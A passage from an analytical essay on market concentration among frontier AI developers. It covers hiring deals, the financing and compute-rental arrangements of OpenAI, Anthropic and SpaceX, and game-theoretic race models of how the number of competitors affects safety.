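| Leader buys this newcomer | 50, 30, 15, 5 | 3,650 |
| Newcomer takes 10 points from the leader instead | 30, 30, 20, 10, 10 | 2,400 |
| Former leader buys this newcomer | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |

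A newcomer that takes its customers from the leader lowers the index four times as much, and if the leader buys it back, the market merely returns to where it was. The danger comes from newcomers that weaken the smaller developers and then sell to the biggest. Let q be the chance that the leader buys the newcomer in the 2,850 case. The expected change in the index is

(1 − q) × (−150) + q × 650

which is negative only if q is below 150/800, or about 19 percent.

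The buyer may be a weaker developer. SpaceX, whose AI business had fallen behind, paid $60 billion for Cursor, a start-up that makes a coding tool, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. If the smallest developer in the example, with five percent, bought the newcomer, the index would rise by only 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, to 2,950, still lower than before the newcomer entered. Such a purchase can help competition by making a weak developer strong enough to challenge the leader.

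A minority stake does not change the index, because the index treats the two companies as separate. But a company that owns part of a rival loses less when a customer leaves for that rival, so it has less reason to compete for that customer. The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a correction in 2000. If a company with share a is entitled to a fraction β of the profits of a company with share b, but has no say in how that company acts, their modified index is higher by βab. If the leader has 40 percent of the market and a 15 percent stake in the newcomer, which has 10 percent, this adds 0.15 × 40 × 10 = 60 points, so the modified index falls by 90 points instead of 150.

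### Hiring deals

Technology companies have preferred to hire a start-up's leaders and pay to license its technology rather than buy it, perhaps partly because competition authorities review large purchases. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion less than a year before Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, went to Microsoft to run its consumer AI business. Inflection turned from its own chatbot to selling AI to businesses.

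That June, Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, as part of a deal with the start-up, and he then led work on agents at Amazon. In August, Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, who had left Google to start the company. He became one of the technical leaders of Gemini. All three start-ups survived as legal entities, but the people most able to build a competing model now worked for a technology giant.

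The HHI barely changes after such a loss. If a start-up with one percent of the market joins a leader with 40 percent, the index rises by 80 points, and the American guidelines presume harm only when a merger in a highly concentrated market adds more than 100. Inflection's share was probably even smaller. Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring counted as a merger, but cleared it in September 2024 because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Inflection's user numbers gave it little basis for any other conclusion. But Microsoft may have removed the chance that Inflection would become an important competitor later, which current market shares don't measure.

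Some of the three companies might have closed even without these deals, because training costs are rising so fast. Investors may also be more willing to fund a new developer if a larger company might pay for its staff should it fail, so a ban on hiring deals could reduce the number of start-ups. But if a founder wants to counterbalance the leading developers, a deal that moves the team to one of them has the opposite effect.

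### OpenAI and Microsoft

Nearly the same thing happened to OpenAI in November 2023. Its non-profit board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back as chief executive within five days. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it had the money and computers to take in almost all of OpenAI's staff, so the directors could not enforce their decision without risking the loss of the company they were supposed to govern.

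OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft because it needed money. In 2019, Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI's non-profit kept control of the new for-profit company and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, so improvements to those models also strengthened a much larger company.

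The relationship loosened as OpenAI grew. By the summer of 2024 Microsoft was naming OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power for a right of first refusal, which it gave up that October. OpenAI signed large contracts with Oracle, Amazon and others.

The October 2025 agreement also completed OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The conversion removed the caps on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the power to appoint the board. Microsoft received about 27 percent, then worth around $135 billion, along with rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032 and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's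 cloud services.

OpenAI had gained the freedom to choose its suppliers by placing a very large order with Microsoft, its old one. Microsoft had become a part-owner that OpenAI could compete with and, to some extent, refuse. In commercial terms, OpenAI was now an independent rival to Google, though it was very different from the non-profit its founders had announced. The non-profit holds only 26 percent, so most of the profits from any success will go to other shareholders.

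### Anthropic, Amazon and Google

Anthropic spread its dependence across several suppliers. Amazon invested $8 billion between 2023 and 2024, and in April 2026 promised up to $25 billion more, with $5 billion paid immediately and the rest dependent on milestones, according to inter.capital, an investment site. In return, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If Amazon invests the full $33 billion, it will get about three dollars in cloud orders for every dollar invested, plus shares in Anthropic.

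Google also both invests in Anthropic and supplies it. Under another agreement from April 2026, Broadcom will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of Google-designed chips between 2027 and 2031. According to Augment, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would cover some of the lenders' risk that the chips lose their value. Anthropic gets capacity this way without paying for all of it in advance, and Google gains a large customer for chips that compete with Nvidia's.

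The suppliers have made large gains as shareholders. Amazon's Anthropic stock rose in value by $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which cites Amazon's quarterly report. When Anthropic wins a customer from Amazon's own models, Amazon loses a sale but gains as a shareholder and as the company that rents Anthropic its computers.

Amazon and Google cannot vote to change Anthropic's strategy, however much of its stock they own, because the founders and the trust hold the deciding votes. Anthropic states in its October 2026 filing that the holders of its non-voting shares are primarily strategic business partners. Those shares generally convert to voting shares only when a partner sells them to an outsider.

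Anthropic's cloud providers could still affect it as suppliers, by delaying capacity or raising prices. In November 2025 it added a third provider, Microsoft, which agreed to invest up to $5 billion while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI's main backer now also had a stake in OpenAI's closest competitor. Having three suppliers protects Anthropic to a degree, because one that treated it badly would lose business to the other two. Anthropic would be less protected if all three applied pressure at once, or if a shortage left none of them with chips to spare.

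### xAI and SpaceX

xAI depended much less on the cloud companies, because it built its own data centres. The first, Colossus in Memphis, took under four months to build, according to Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*. In March 2025 xAI merged with Musk's social network X, and in February 2026 SpaceX acquired the combined company, a date given in *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25B/month and other things hidden in the S-1*. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Musk was dissolving xAI as a separate company and making it a part of SpaceX called SpaceXAI.

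On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX. By June the agreement covered about 325,000 chips at two sites for $1.25 billion a month, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated as nearly $45 billion through May 2029. An earlier draft of Anthropic's filing had a ceiling of $84.5 billion, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*, 龙's Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. The October version had a ceiling of $120.5 billion and a monthly price of about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

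Accounts differ on why SpaceX, itself a frontier developer, rented so much of its equipment to a competitor. SpaceX presented the deal as a sensible use of spare capacity. Its prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), said it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II while giving outside customers access to "select compute capacity". Bloomberg's sources, cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), said SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Analysts told Fortune that the deal was mostly about SpaceX's coming share sale, for which a famous AI customer would be useful. All three explanations may be right, since a data centre that worked badly for Grok was worth more to SpaceX rented out, especially just before it asked investors for money.

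Musk insisted that he was not leaving the race. He wrote that the rental was short-term and that "We might need it back at some point", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* (2026). But in June Google also agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, for $920 million a month until mid-2029, or about $30 billion in all, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The deal covers roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). Musk, who had helped found OpenAI because he feared Google, had now agreed to rent Google the chips it needed to meet demand. Over the summer SpaceX also held talks with Microsoft, according to The Information's *How SpaceX’s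 AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*.

By November, Musk was open about the reason. The New York Times, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that he had told employees SpaceX was falling behind in AI. According to Faisal's (2026) account of the report, *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, he said that how much money each chip earned mattered most, and that companies that could not cover the cost of their chips might go bankrupt or end up renting them out. Kitson adds that SpaceX had ended an AI tutoring programme and disbanded the team behind Grok's image and video tools, while planning $74 billion of new facilities in Texas and Arizona.

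Renting out compute has changed SpaceX's business. Udinmwen (2026), in *Sell compute because we can't compete*, puts the rentals at more than half of its income, but SpaceX's reports are consistent with that only for the end of the year. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) shows that SpaceX's largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5 percent of its $14.6 billion in third-quarter revenue. Revenue from all other sources was about $3.2 billion a month. If that amount stays the same while Anthropic pays $3.1 billion a month and Google pays $0.9 billion, the two companies will supply roughly 56 percent of SpaceX's revenue.

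Musk's measure of money per chip helps explain why a latecomer's computing power tends to end up with the leaders. A developer makes more money by renting out a chip whenever someone offers more than it earns by running its own models on that chip. The developer whose models are most in demand can usually offer the most. This can happen even when the latecomer does well as a business, and SpaceX may make more money from renting out chips than it ever would have from Grok. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Meta, another company with plenty of chips and a weaker model, was in talks to lease capacity to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years.

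Renting out computing power can raise concentration substantially even though no company buys another. Suppose the leader uses 40 percent of the industry's computing power and a latecomer uses 10 percent, and the latecomer then rents half of its share to the leader. A concentration index based on computing power in use rises by 45² + 5² − 40² − 10² = 350 points, while one based on chip ownership doesn't change.

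A rental is easier to reverse than a sale. Either side can cancel the Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice, which can be given from January 2027 for one agreement and from March 2027 for the other. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity or use it for its own models. It could therefore return to the race, and it has some power over Anthropic. At full delivery, the SpaceX agreements cost about $37 billion a year. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects about $45.8 billion of capacity under its longer-term commitments to other suppliers in the year to September 2027. Another $213.8 billion depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or comes with a right to cancel, and little of it is due before then. If SpaceX took its chips back in the spring of 2027, Anthropic would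 have to replace a large part of its supply at short notice.

Meanwhile, SpaceX has entered the cloud market, renting out computing power on a scale that only a few companies can match. Its customers include Reflection AI, a start-up, according to 龙. xAI may have done more to give other developers another place to rent chips than to spread control of frontier models.

### Whether the counterweights worked

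Supporters of new projects can reply that the two most important ones, Anthropic and OpenAI, did what their founders had hoped. They now make the two highest-scoring models, and Google, which could have bought either company cheaply early on, has to compete with both. Neither company is a subsidiary, and Google has no say at OpenAI and little or no vote through its shares in Anthropic.

The traffic figures support this reply only in part. OpenAI has kept Google to 22 percent of visits, but has 65 percent itself. If OpenAI did not exist and its users were spread over the other chatbots in proportion to their present shares, Google would have 22/35 of visits, or about 63 percent. The index would be between 4,025 and 4,841, depending on how the smaller companies divide the rest, compared with 4,718 to 4,818 now. By this rough estimate, OpenAI replaced one dominant chatbot with another and left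 the market about as concentrated as it would otherwise have been.

The calculation is crude. Without OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would not exist in their present form, and chatbots might have become popular later or in a different way. The comparison would probably look better for the counterweights among business customers, where Anthropic is strong. Even if the index were the same, people who distrusted Google would care that a company outside its control now had the larger share. Altman and Musk were worried about Google in particular as well as concentration in general, and OpenAI clearly succeeded in addressing their worry about Google.

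Their success is weak evidence about the next founder's chances. Of the six start-ups described here, two became independent rivals to Google, three lost their leaders to larger companies, and one became part of a rocket company that rents chips to its competitors. These six are not a representative sample, because many developers failed before becoming well known and others are too young to judge.

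OpenAI and Anthropic also had help that newcomers may not get. Microsoft wanted to challenge Google, and Amazon wanted to compete with Microsoft, so each had a reason to finance a developer it did not control. Rivalry among the cloud companies later let both start-ups bargain for better terms and add suppliers. Today, a newcomer would be dealing with cloud companies that already own large stakes in the leading developers. These companies would still want another customer, but any business the newcomer took from OpenAI or Anthropic would cost at least one of them money.

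Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition among the leading developers in 2024, but thought that economies of scale might make the market more concentrated later. Among other risks, they examined whether the market would tip, meaning that one developer's advantages would reinforce each other until the rest could no longer keep up. That has not happened among the top three developers, but it may have begun among companies with weaker models, since they are finding that they make more money by letting others use their chips than by using the chips themselves.

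## Models in which more competitors mean less safety

Each additional rival makes it more likely that another company will release a comparable model while a developer is still testing its own. Whether the developer then cuts its tests short depends on how much it would lose by releasing second and how much it would suffer from an accident the tests would have prevented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this pressure as real, since a company that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious one.

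Researchers use formal models to estimate how much competitive pressure grows when another developer enters. They solve for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would do better by changing only its own. A newcomer shifts the equilibrium, so its effect on safety in these models includes the changes it causes in other developers' choices.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016, models N developers racing to build the first powerful AI. Each developer has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the outcome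 because the race is already over.

A developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Musk and Sutskever, who feared a dictatorship under the head of DeepMind, would presumably have had a high e.

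The size of μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If μ is 1, a developer that drops all precautions gains as much as the gap in skill between the weakest and strongest possible developers. If μ is 5, it gains only a fifth of that gap.

What the developers choose depends on what they know. Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. If all developers choose the same s and one of them lowers it by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e, provided that the AI works, so the developer gains s × e × ε/μ. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if it wins, which has a probability of 1/N, so the cost is ε/N. Gain and cost balance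 when

s = μ/(eN)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(eN). (If μ is at least eN, everyone chooses full safety.) With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50 percent for two developers, 67 percent for three, 75 percent for four and 80 percent for five.

In this version, adding rivals reduces the expected downside of cutting corners for each developer, while the gain stays at ε/μ for any N. A developer in a crowded race will probably lose anyway, so its own carelessness is less likely to be what causes the disaster.

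The formula multiplies enmity (e) by the number of developers (N), so halving enmity offsets doubling the number of developers. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Founding a new company out of distrust instead raises N. If the founders mind losing more than the other developers do, it probably also raises the average e, although the model cannot represent this because it gives every developer the same e.

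If each developer knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses

s = x/(e(N − 1) + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. Weak developers take the most risks. When skill matters little, more developers again mean more danger, but when skill matters a lot, more developers make the race safer. Take μ = 5 and e = 0.5. With two developers, the winner takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5, and both developers are that weak in 9 percent of races. With five, the winner takes risks if its capability is below 3, and all five are that weak in 8 percent of races. The winner's risk in those races is also smaller on average, so the total risk falls from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

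If everyone knows everyone's capability, all that counts is the leader's advantage Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up must cut its own to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It gives up if s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the leader can win with a safety of

s = Δ/e

or 1 if the lead is larger than e. With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety of 40 percent, and a lead of 0.1 allows 20 percent. The average lead is μ/(N + 1), so it shrinks from a third of μ with two developers to a sixth with five.

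The formulas give these risks of disaster for e = 0.5:

| What developers know | μ = 1, two developers | μ = 1, five developers | μ = 5, two developers | μ = 5, five developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The bottom row is the most relevant today, because benchmarks and leaderboards show developers roughly where their rivals stand. In this case, a newcomer that comes third or lower has no effect, because the gap between the top two stays the same. A newcomer just behind or just ahead of the leader makes the race much more dangerous, while one far ahead of everyone makes it safer. By this reasoning, the newest companies do little harm, since their budgets are tiny compared with Anthropic's. But a newcomer strong enough to balance the leader would also narrow the leader's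 margin.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a race is always safest when nobody has any information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) partly revised this. In its model, a small lead makes victory more likely but does not always decide the race. When rivals learn about each other, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Public information is less risky than private information unless small leads are nearly decisive.

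### Dividing a fixed pool

In the Oxford model, a new developer leaves the others' capabilities unchanged. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that share a limited pool of resources. Each firm divides its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. When more firms divide the same pool, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom when it does.

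An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose each developer spends a share a of its resources on speed, and that its AI, if it arrives first, causes doom with probability a. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no doom, and doom costs every developer 3. A developer's chance of winning is proportional to the square of what it spends on speed. If all spend the same share, a small increase in one developer's share raises its chance of winning at a rate of 2(N − 1)/(N²a), and winning instead of losing is worth 1 − a. The increase also raises the risk from its own AI, which costs it (1 + 3)/N. Setting gain equal to cost gives

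a = (N − 1)/(3N − 1)

The share of the pool spent on speed is 20 percent with two developers, 25 percent with three, 27 percent with four and 29 percent with five. With a fixed pool of $100 billion, two developers would spend $20 billion on speed and five would spend about $29 billion.

The example also has a version of what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size. The expected payoff from being first is (1 − a) − 3a, or 1 − 4a, which is 0.2 with two developers, zero with three and about −0.09 with four. A lone developer facing the same odds as those four would not build AGI. But if one of the four stops and the others carry on as before, the chance of doom is still 27 percent, and the one that stopped has given up its chance of the prize. Each developer therefore continues, because its expected payoff is −0.64 if it continues and −0.82 if it stops.

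Dziuda explained the real model in much the same way to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She said that because a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

This might explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions to build the technology. It might also explain why they ask for regulation, as UChicago Harris points out, because a rule that binds every company relieves each one of the pressure to keep up. But a founder who believes his own company is safer than the others would also warn people and keep building, so this behaviour is weak evidence that the industry has passed the critical size.

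The critical number of developers depends on how bad doom is for them compared with how good the prize is. In the example, if doom means a loss of 2 instead of 3, the critical number rises from three to four. If the loss is 1 or less, there is no critical number, and being first is worth having however many developers compete. Nobody has measured these values for the real industry.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but that the effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the industry has passed the critical size. Below that size, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk when there are many developers and increase it when there are few. Dziuda favours policies that limit the number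 of competitors and then give those that remain enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities. On this account, a newcomer that takes the industry past the critical size would also make later investment in its rivals more dangerous.

### How much safety a month must buy

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) expresses the same pressure in terms of time. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculated how much risk another month of delay must remove before a racing developer accepts the delay.

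In his model, N developers go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A developer that devotes a larger share to capability research finishes sooner. But because computing power keeps growing, halving that share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens its takeoff only from 18 to 22.1 months.

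A developer's models also create a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. Slowing down lowers H by letting researchers learn more about safety before each new level of capability, but raises it by making people live with each dangerous level for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month the value of a month, V. At the speed that three racing developers choose, V is 0.083, so one month's delay would lower H from about 1.39 to 1.30 and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

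A catastrophe at any developer leaves all of them with nothing. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer gets B for surviving, and one of them also wins a prize, Π. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize over a rival by e^κ. Future gains lose value at a rate of r per month.

Suppose all N developers are moving at the same speed, and one considers finishing slightly earlier. Its calculation for each month saved is as follows.

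- **Cost.** The hazard rises by V/N, because this developer's models produce only one Nth of the industry's hazard.
- **Gain from time.** It receives its money sooner, which is worth r.
- **Gain from the contest.** Its chance of the prize, now 1/N, rises by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplied by Π and divided by the amount the developer expects to receive, Π/N + B, this comes to κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of everything the industry can win.

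The developer stops speeding up when cost equals gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The right-hand side is the minimum value another month of delay must have for a developer to accept it. If a common rule set one speed for all developers, that minimum would be only r. No developer could gain a lead, and those who set the rule would count the whole hazard instead of 1/N of it.

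More developers raise the hurdle in two ways. Each is responsible for a smaller part of the hazard, so Nr grows, and each has more rivals to take the prize from, so (N − 1)π grows, even though π itself falls. With Π = 3B, r = 0.25 percent a month and κ = 0.075, the results are:

| Developers | Nr (% a month) | Contest part (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
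|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number under a common rule | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from two developers to three adds 22 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. A fourth adds only six, because four developers already put all their computing power into capability research except the 5 percent for safety. A fifth raises the hurdle to 12.5 percent, but none of them has computing power left to go faster.

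Real developers need revenue from customers to pay for computing power, so they could hardly leave those customers with no capacity. The developers in Gan's model care only about what they receive at the end. If they, too, had to keep some capacity for customers, the fourth developer would add less than six points.

Gan states that these numbers are results for a scenario, not estimates of any real risk. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent for three developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three developers would behave that way. The model's own result is the effect of adding or removing one developer, which also depends on the starting point. Gan also ran a version in which three racing developers face a 25 percent risk and the hurdle for three is 1.7 percent a month. With the same prize, the formula then gives a hurdle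 of about 1.1 percent for two developers and 2.3 percent for four. Additional developers still make one another hurry, but the danger they add to is much smaller. A common rule would lower the risk by 21 percentage points in this version and 69 in the main one.

### New resources or old ones

These models make different assumptions about an added developer. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, developers share a fixed pool of resources, so a new one leaves less for the others. In Gan's model, each developer has its own computing power, so adding a fourth developer increases the industry's total by a third. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the new developer is on average as capable as the others, and they lose nothing when it enters.

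Actual entrants have both drawn on the existing pool of resources and added to it. In the short run they compete with the established leaders for the same researchers and chips. But some of their money might otherwise have gone into another industry, and over several years it pays for factories and data centres that would not have been built without it. A fixed pool is probably the better assumption for an entrant's first year or two, and a growing pool for the years after that.

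A new developer can reduce safety even if it does not make anyone hurry, because if it brings new resources, it may also bring new danger. Gan's main version excludes this effect by scaling the hazard so that four developers at a given speed are together no more dangerous than three. He also tried a version in which each developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. A fourth developer would make each of the others slightly more careful, since the contest part peaks at three. But it would also add a source of danger, and total risk rose with each added developer in his calculations, which covered one to five. If all four kept to the speed of the three, the probability of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.25^(4/3), or 84 percent, and their extra care lowers it only a little.

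An entrant can also compete less seriously and let rivals use its resources, as SpaceX partly did when it rented chips to Anthropic and Google. The result is fewer serious competitors with more resources each, which is roughly what Dziuda recommends for safety, though SpaceX did not give safety as its reason.

### How much the winner takes

The case against entry is much weaker if coming second is nearly as good as coming first. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers who know nothing about their capabilities choose full safety at e = 0, however many of them there are. In Gan's model, halving κ cuts the catastrophe probability for three developers from 75 to 49 percent, slightly more than removing one developer does. Reducing the prize from half to a quarter of what the industry can win gives about the same probability, 48.7 percent. Doubling κ makes three developers behave like four.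 Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more.

The contest also accounts for most of a newcomer's effect on Gan's hurdle. Going from two developers to four raises the contest's part of the hurdle by about five percentage points and the rest by half a point. Gan assumes that each new developer creates another B of value for itself, which makes the prize a smaller share of the total. If the prize always made up half of the total instead, the hurdle would rise faster, from 4.3 percent with two developers to 12.3 percent with four.

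Anthropic has passed OpenAI in sales, so a head start has not settled much in the real market so far. This roughly fits Gan's κ, under which a developer a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 percent chance of the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. But his contest is about AI that can do research on its own. If such AI let the leader pull further ahead, as Korinek and Vipra think possible, the present market would be a poor guide, and a newcomer that seems harmless now could do a lot of harm later.

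Developers could also agree in advance to share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added such an agreement to the Oxford model. The winner gives a fraction τ of its profits to good causes. If developers value a donated dollar at v dollars, the effective enmity is

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τ(1 − v))

Suppose e is 0.8, the winner gives away half, and v is 0.6. Effective enmity falls to 0.8 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.5. With a known lead of 0.2, the winner's safety then rises from 25 to 40 percent. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor has signed it, so that nobody gives up profits alone. A single newcomer that refuses to sign can then stop the clause from applying to anyone.

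### Whether everyone shares the risk

All three models assume that a catastrophe caused by any developer hits every developer. Each developer therefore has too little reason to be careful, because it mostly endangers others. The models differ in whose carelessness affects the risk. In the Oxford model only the winner's does, so a newcomer in third place is harmless. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's effect on safety grows, so a weak developer that can still cause a disaster deserves more concern than the Oxford model implies. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumed that the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone. He got the opposite result about the number of competitors, with two being more reckless than three or more. A year later he co-authored the fixed-pool model.

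Economists also disagree about whether greater danger makes developers slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which rivals rush to deploy AI even though they expect a loss from doing so. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because a developer that expects the same catastrophe whether it leads or follows can at least hope to win the prize by leading. The proposed remedies are to share the prize and to make developers legally liable for the harm they cause, which raises the cost of unsafe deployment.

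Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They point out that developers in the Oxford and fixed-pool models choose only once. The same is true in Gan's model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time and see what the other is doing. Both earn profits along the way, and a disaster would end those profits for good. If the risk is low, both race. If it is moderate, they may either race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high enough, racing at full speed forever is no longer an equilibrium, because each firm has too much to lose and can slow down without giving its rival a permanent lead.

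That model has only two firms, so it cannot show the effect of adding a third. A third would probably make restraint harder, since each firm would have to watch and trust two others. But the result weakens the claim that rivals must race, particularly for established leaders with large profits to protect. A newcomer with no profits has less to lose and might be the one that refuses to slow down.

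Many accidents are not catastrophes and mostly hurt the company responsible and its customers. If customers can easily switch after a leak or a harmful answer, another competitor gives a developer more reason to be careful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition among firms building products on one provider's AI strengthens their incentive to invest in safety, but also cuts the profits that pay for the investment. Competition could affect frontier developers the same way for failures that customers notice, but it gives them no comparable reason to guard against a disaster that would hurt their rivals' customers just as much.

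## Models in which an added competitor does no harm or helps

In Polborn's model, two rivals can be more dangerous than three. The model starts from the Manhattan Project, whose physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. If a strong enough bomb would do that, the danger comes from whoever builds the strongest bomb, and weaker bombs don't add to it.

### One threshold for everyone

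In this model, each of N developers chooses x, which measures how few restrictions it puts on its AI. If the highest x reaches an unknown threshold, a catastrophe hits every developer. Otherwise, they compete for a prize, and each developer's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of everyone's x^α. When α is high, a small advantage in x nearly decides the contest.

A catastrophe is worth −1 to a developer, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and surviving with it is worth π. (In Gan's model, π instead stood for the prize's share of everything the industry can win.) At π = 1, a developer would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and taking a 50% chance of the prize and a 50% chance of catastrophe. Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, at first thought it better to live under the Nazis than to run any risk of ending mankind, which corresponds to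 π = 0.

All developers end up with the same x. A developer that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up strength without making anybody safer, so it drops restrictions until it has caught up. Suppose, then, that all have the same x and one of them raises it by 1 percent. Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and each of those is worth π if there is no catastrophe. But everyone's chance of survival falls by ε percent, and the developer values survival at 1 + π/N more than catastrophe. Gain and cost balance when

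ε = α × (N − 1)π / (N(N + π))

Usually ε rises as restrictions loosen, so a larger right-hand side means a more reckless industry. The fraction after α is the pressure towards recklessness. In Polborn's numerical example, the risk of catastrophe is proportional to x, and the odds of catastrophe (its probability divided by the probability of survival) then equal α times the pressure. With α = 3, the formula gives:

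| Developers | Pressure, π = 0.1 | Catastrophe, π = 0.1 | Pressure, π = 5 | Catastrophe, π = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 6.7% | 0.357 | 52% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 6.1% | 0.417 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 5.2% | 0.417 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.016 | 4.5% | 0.400 | 55% |

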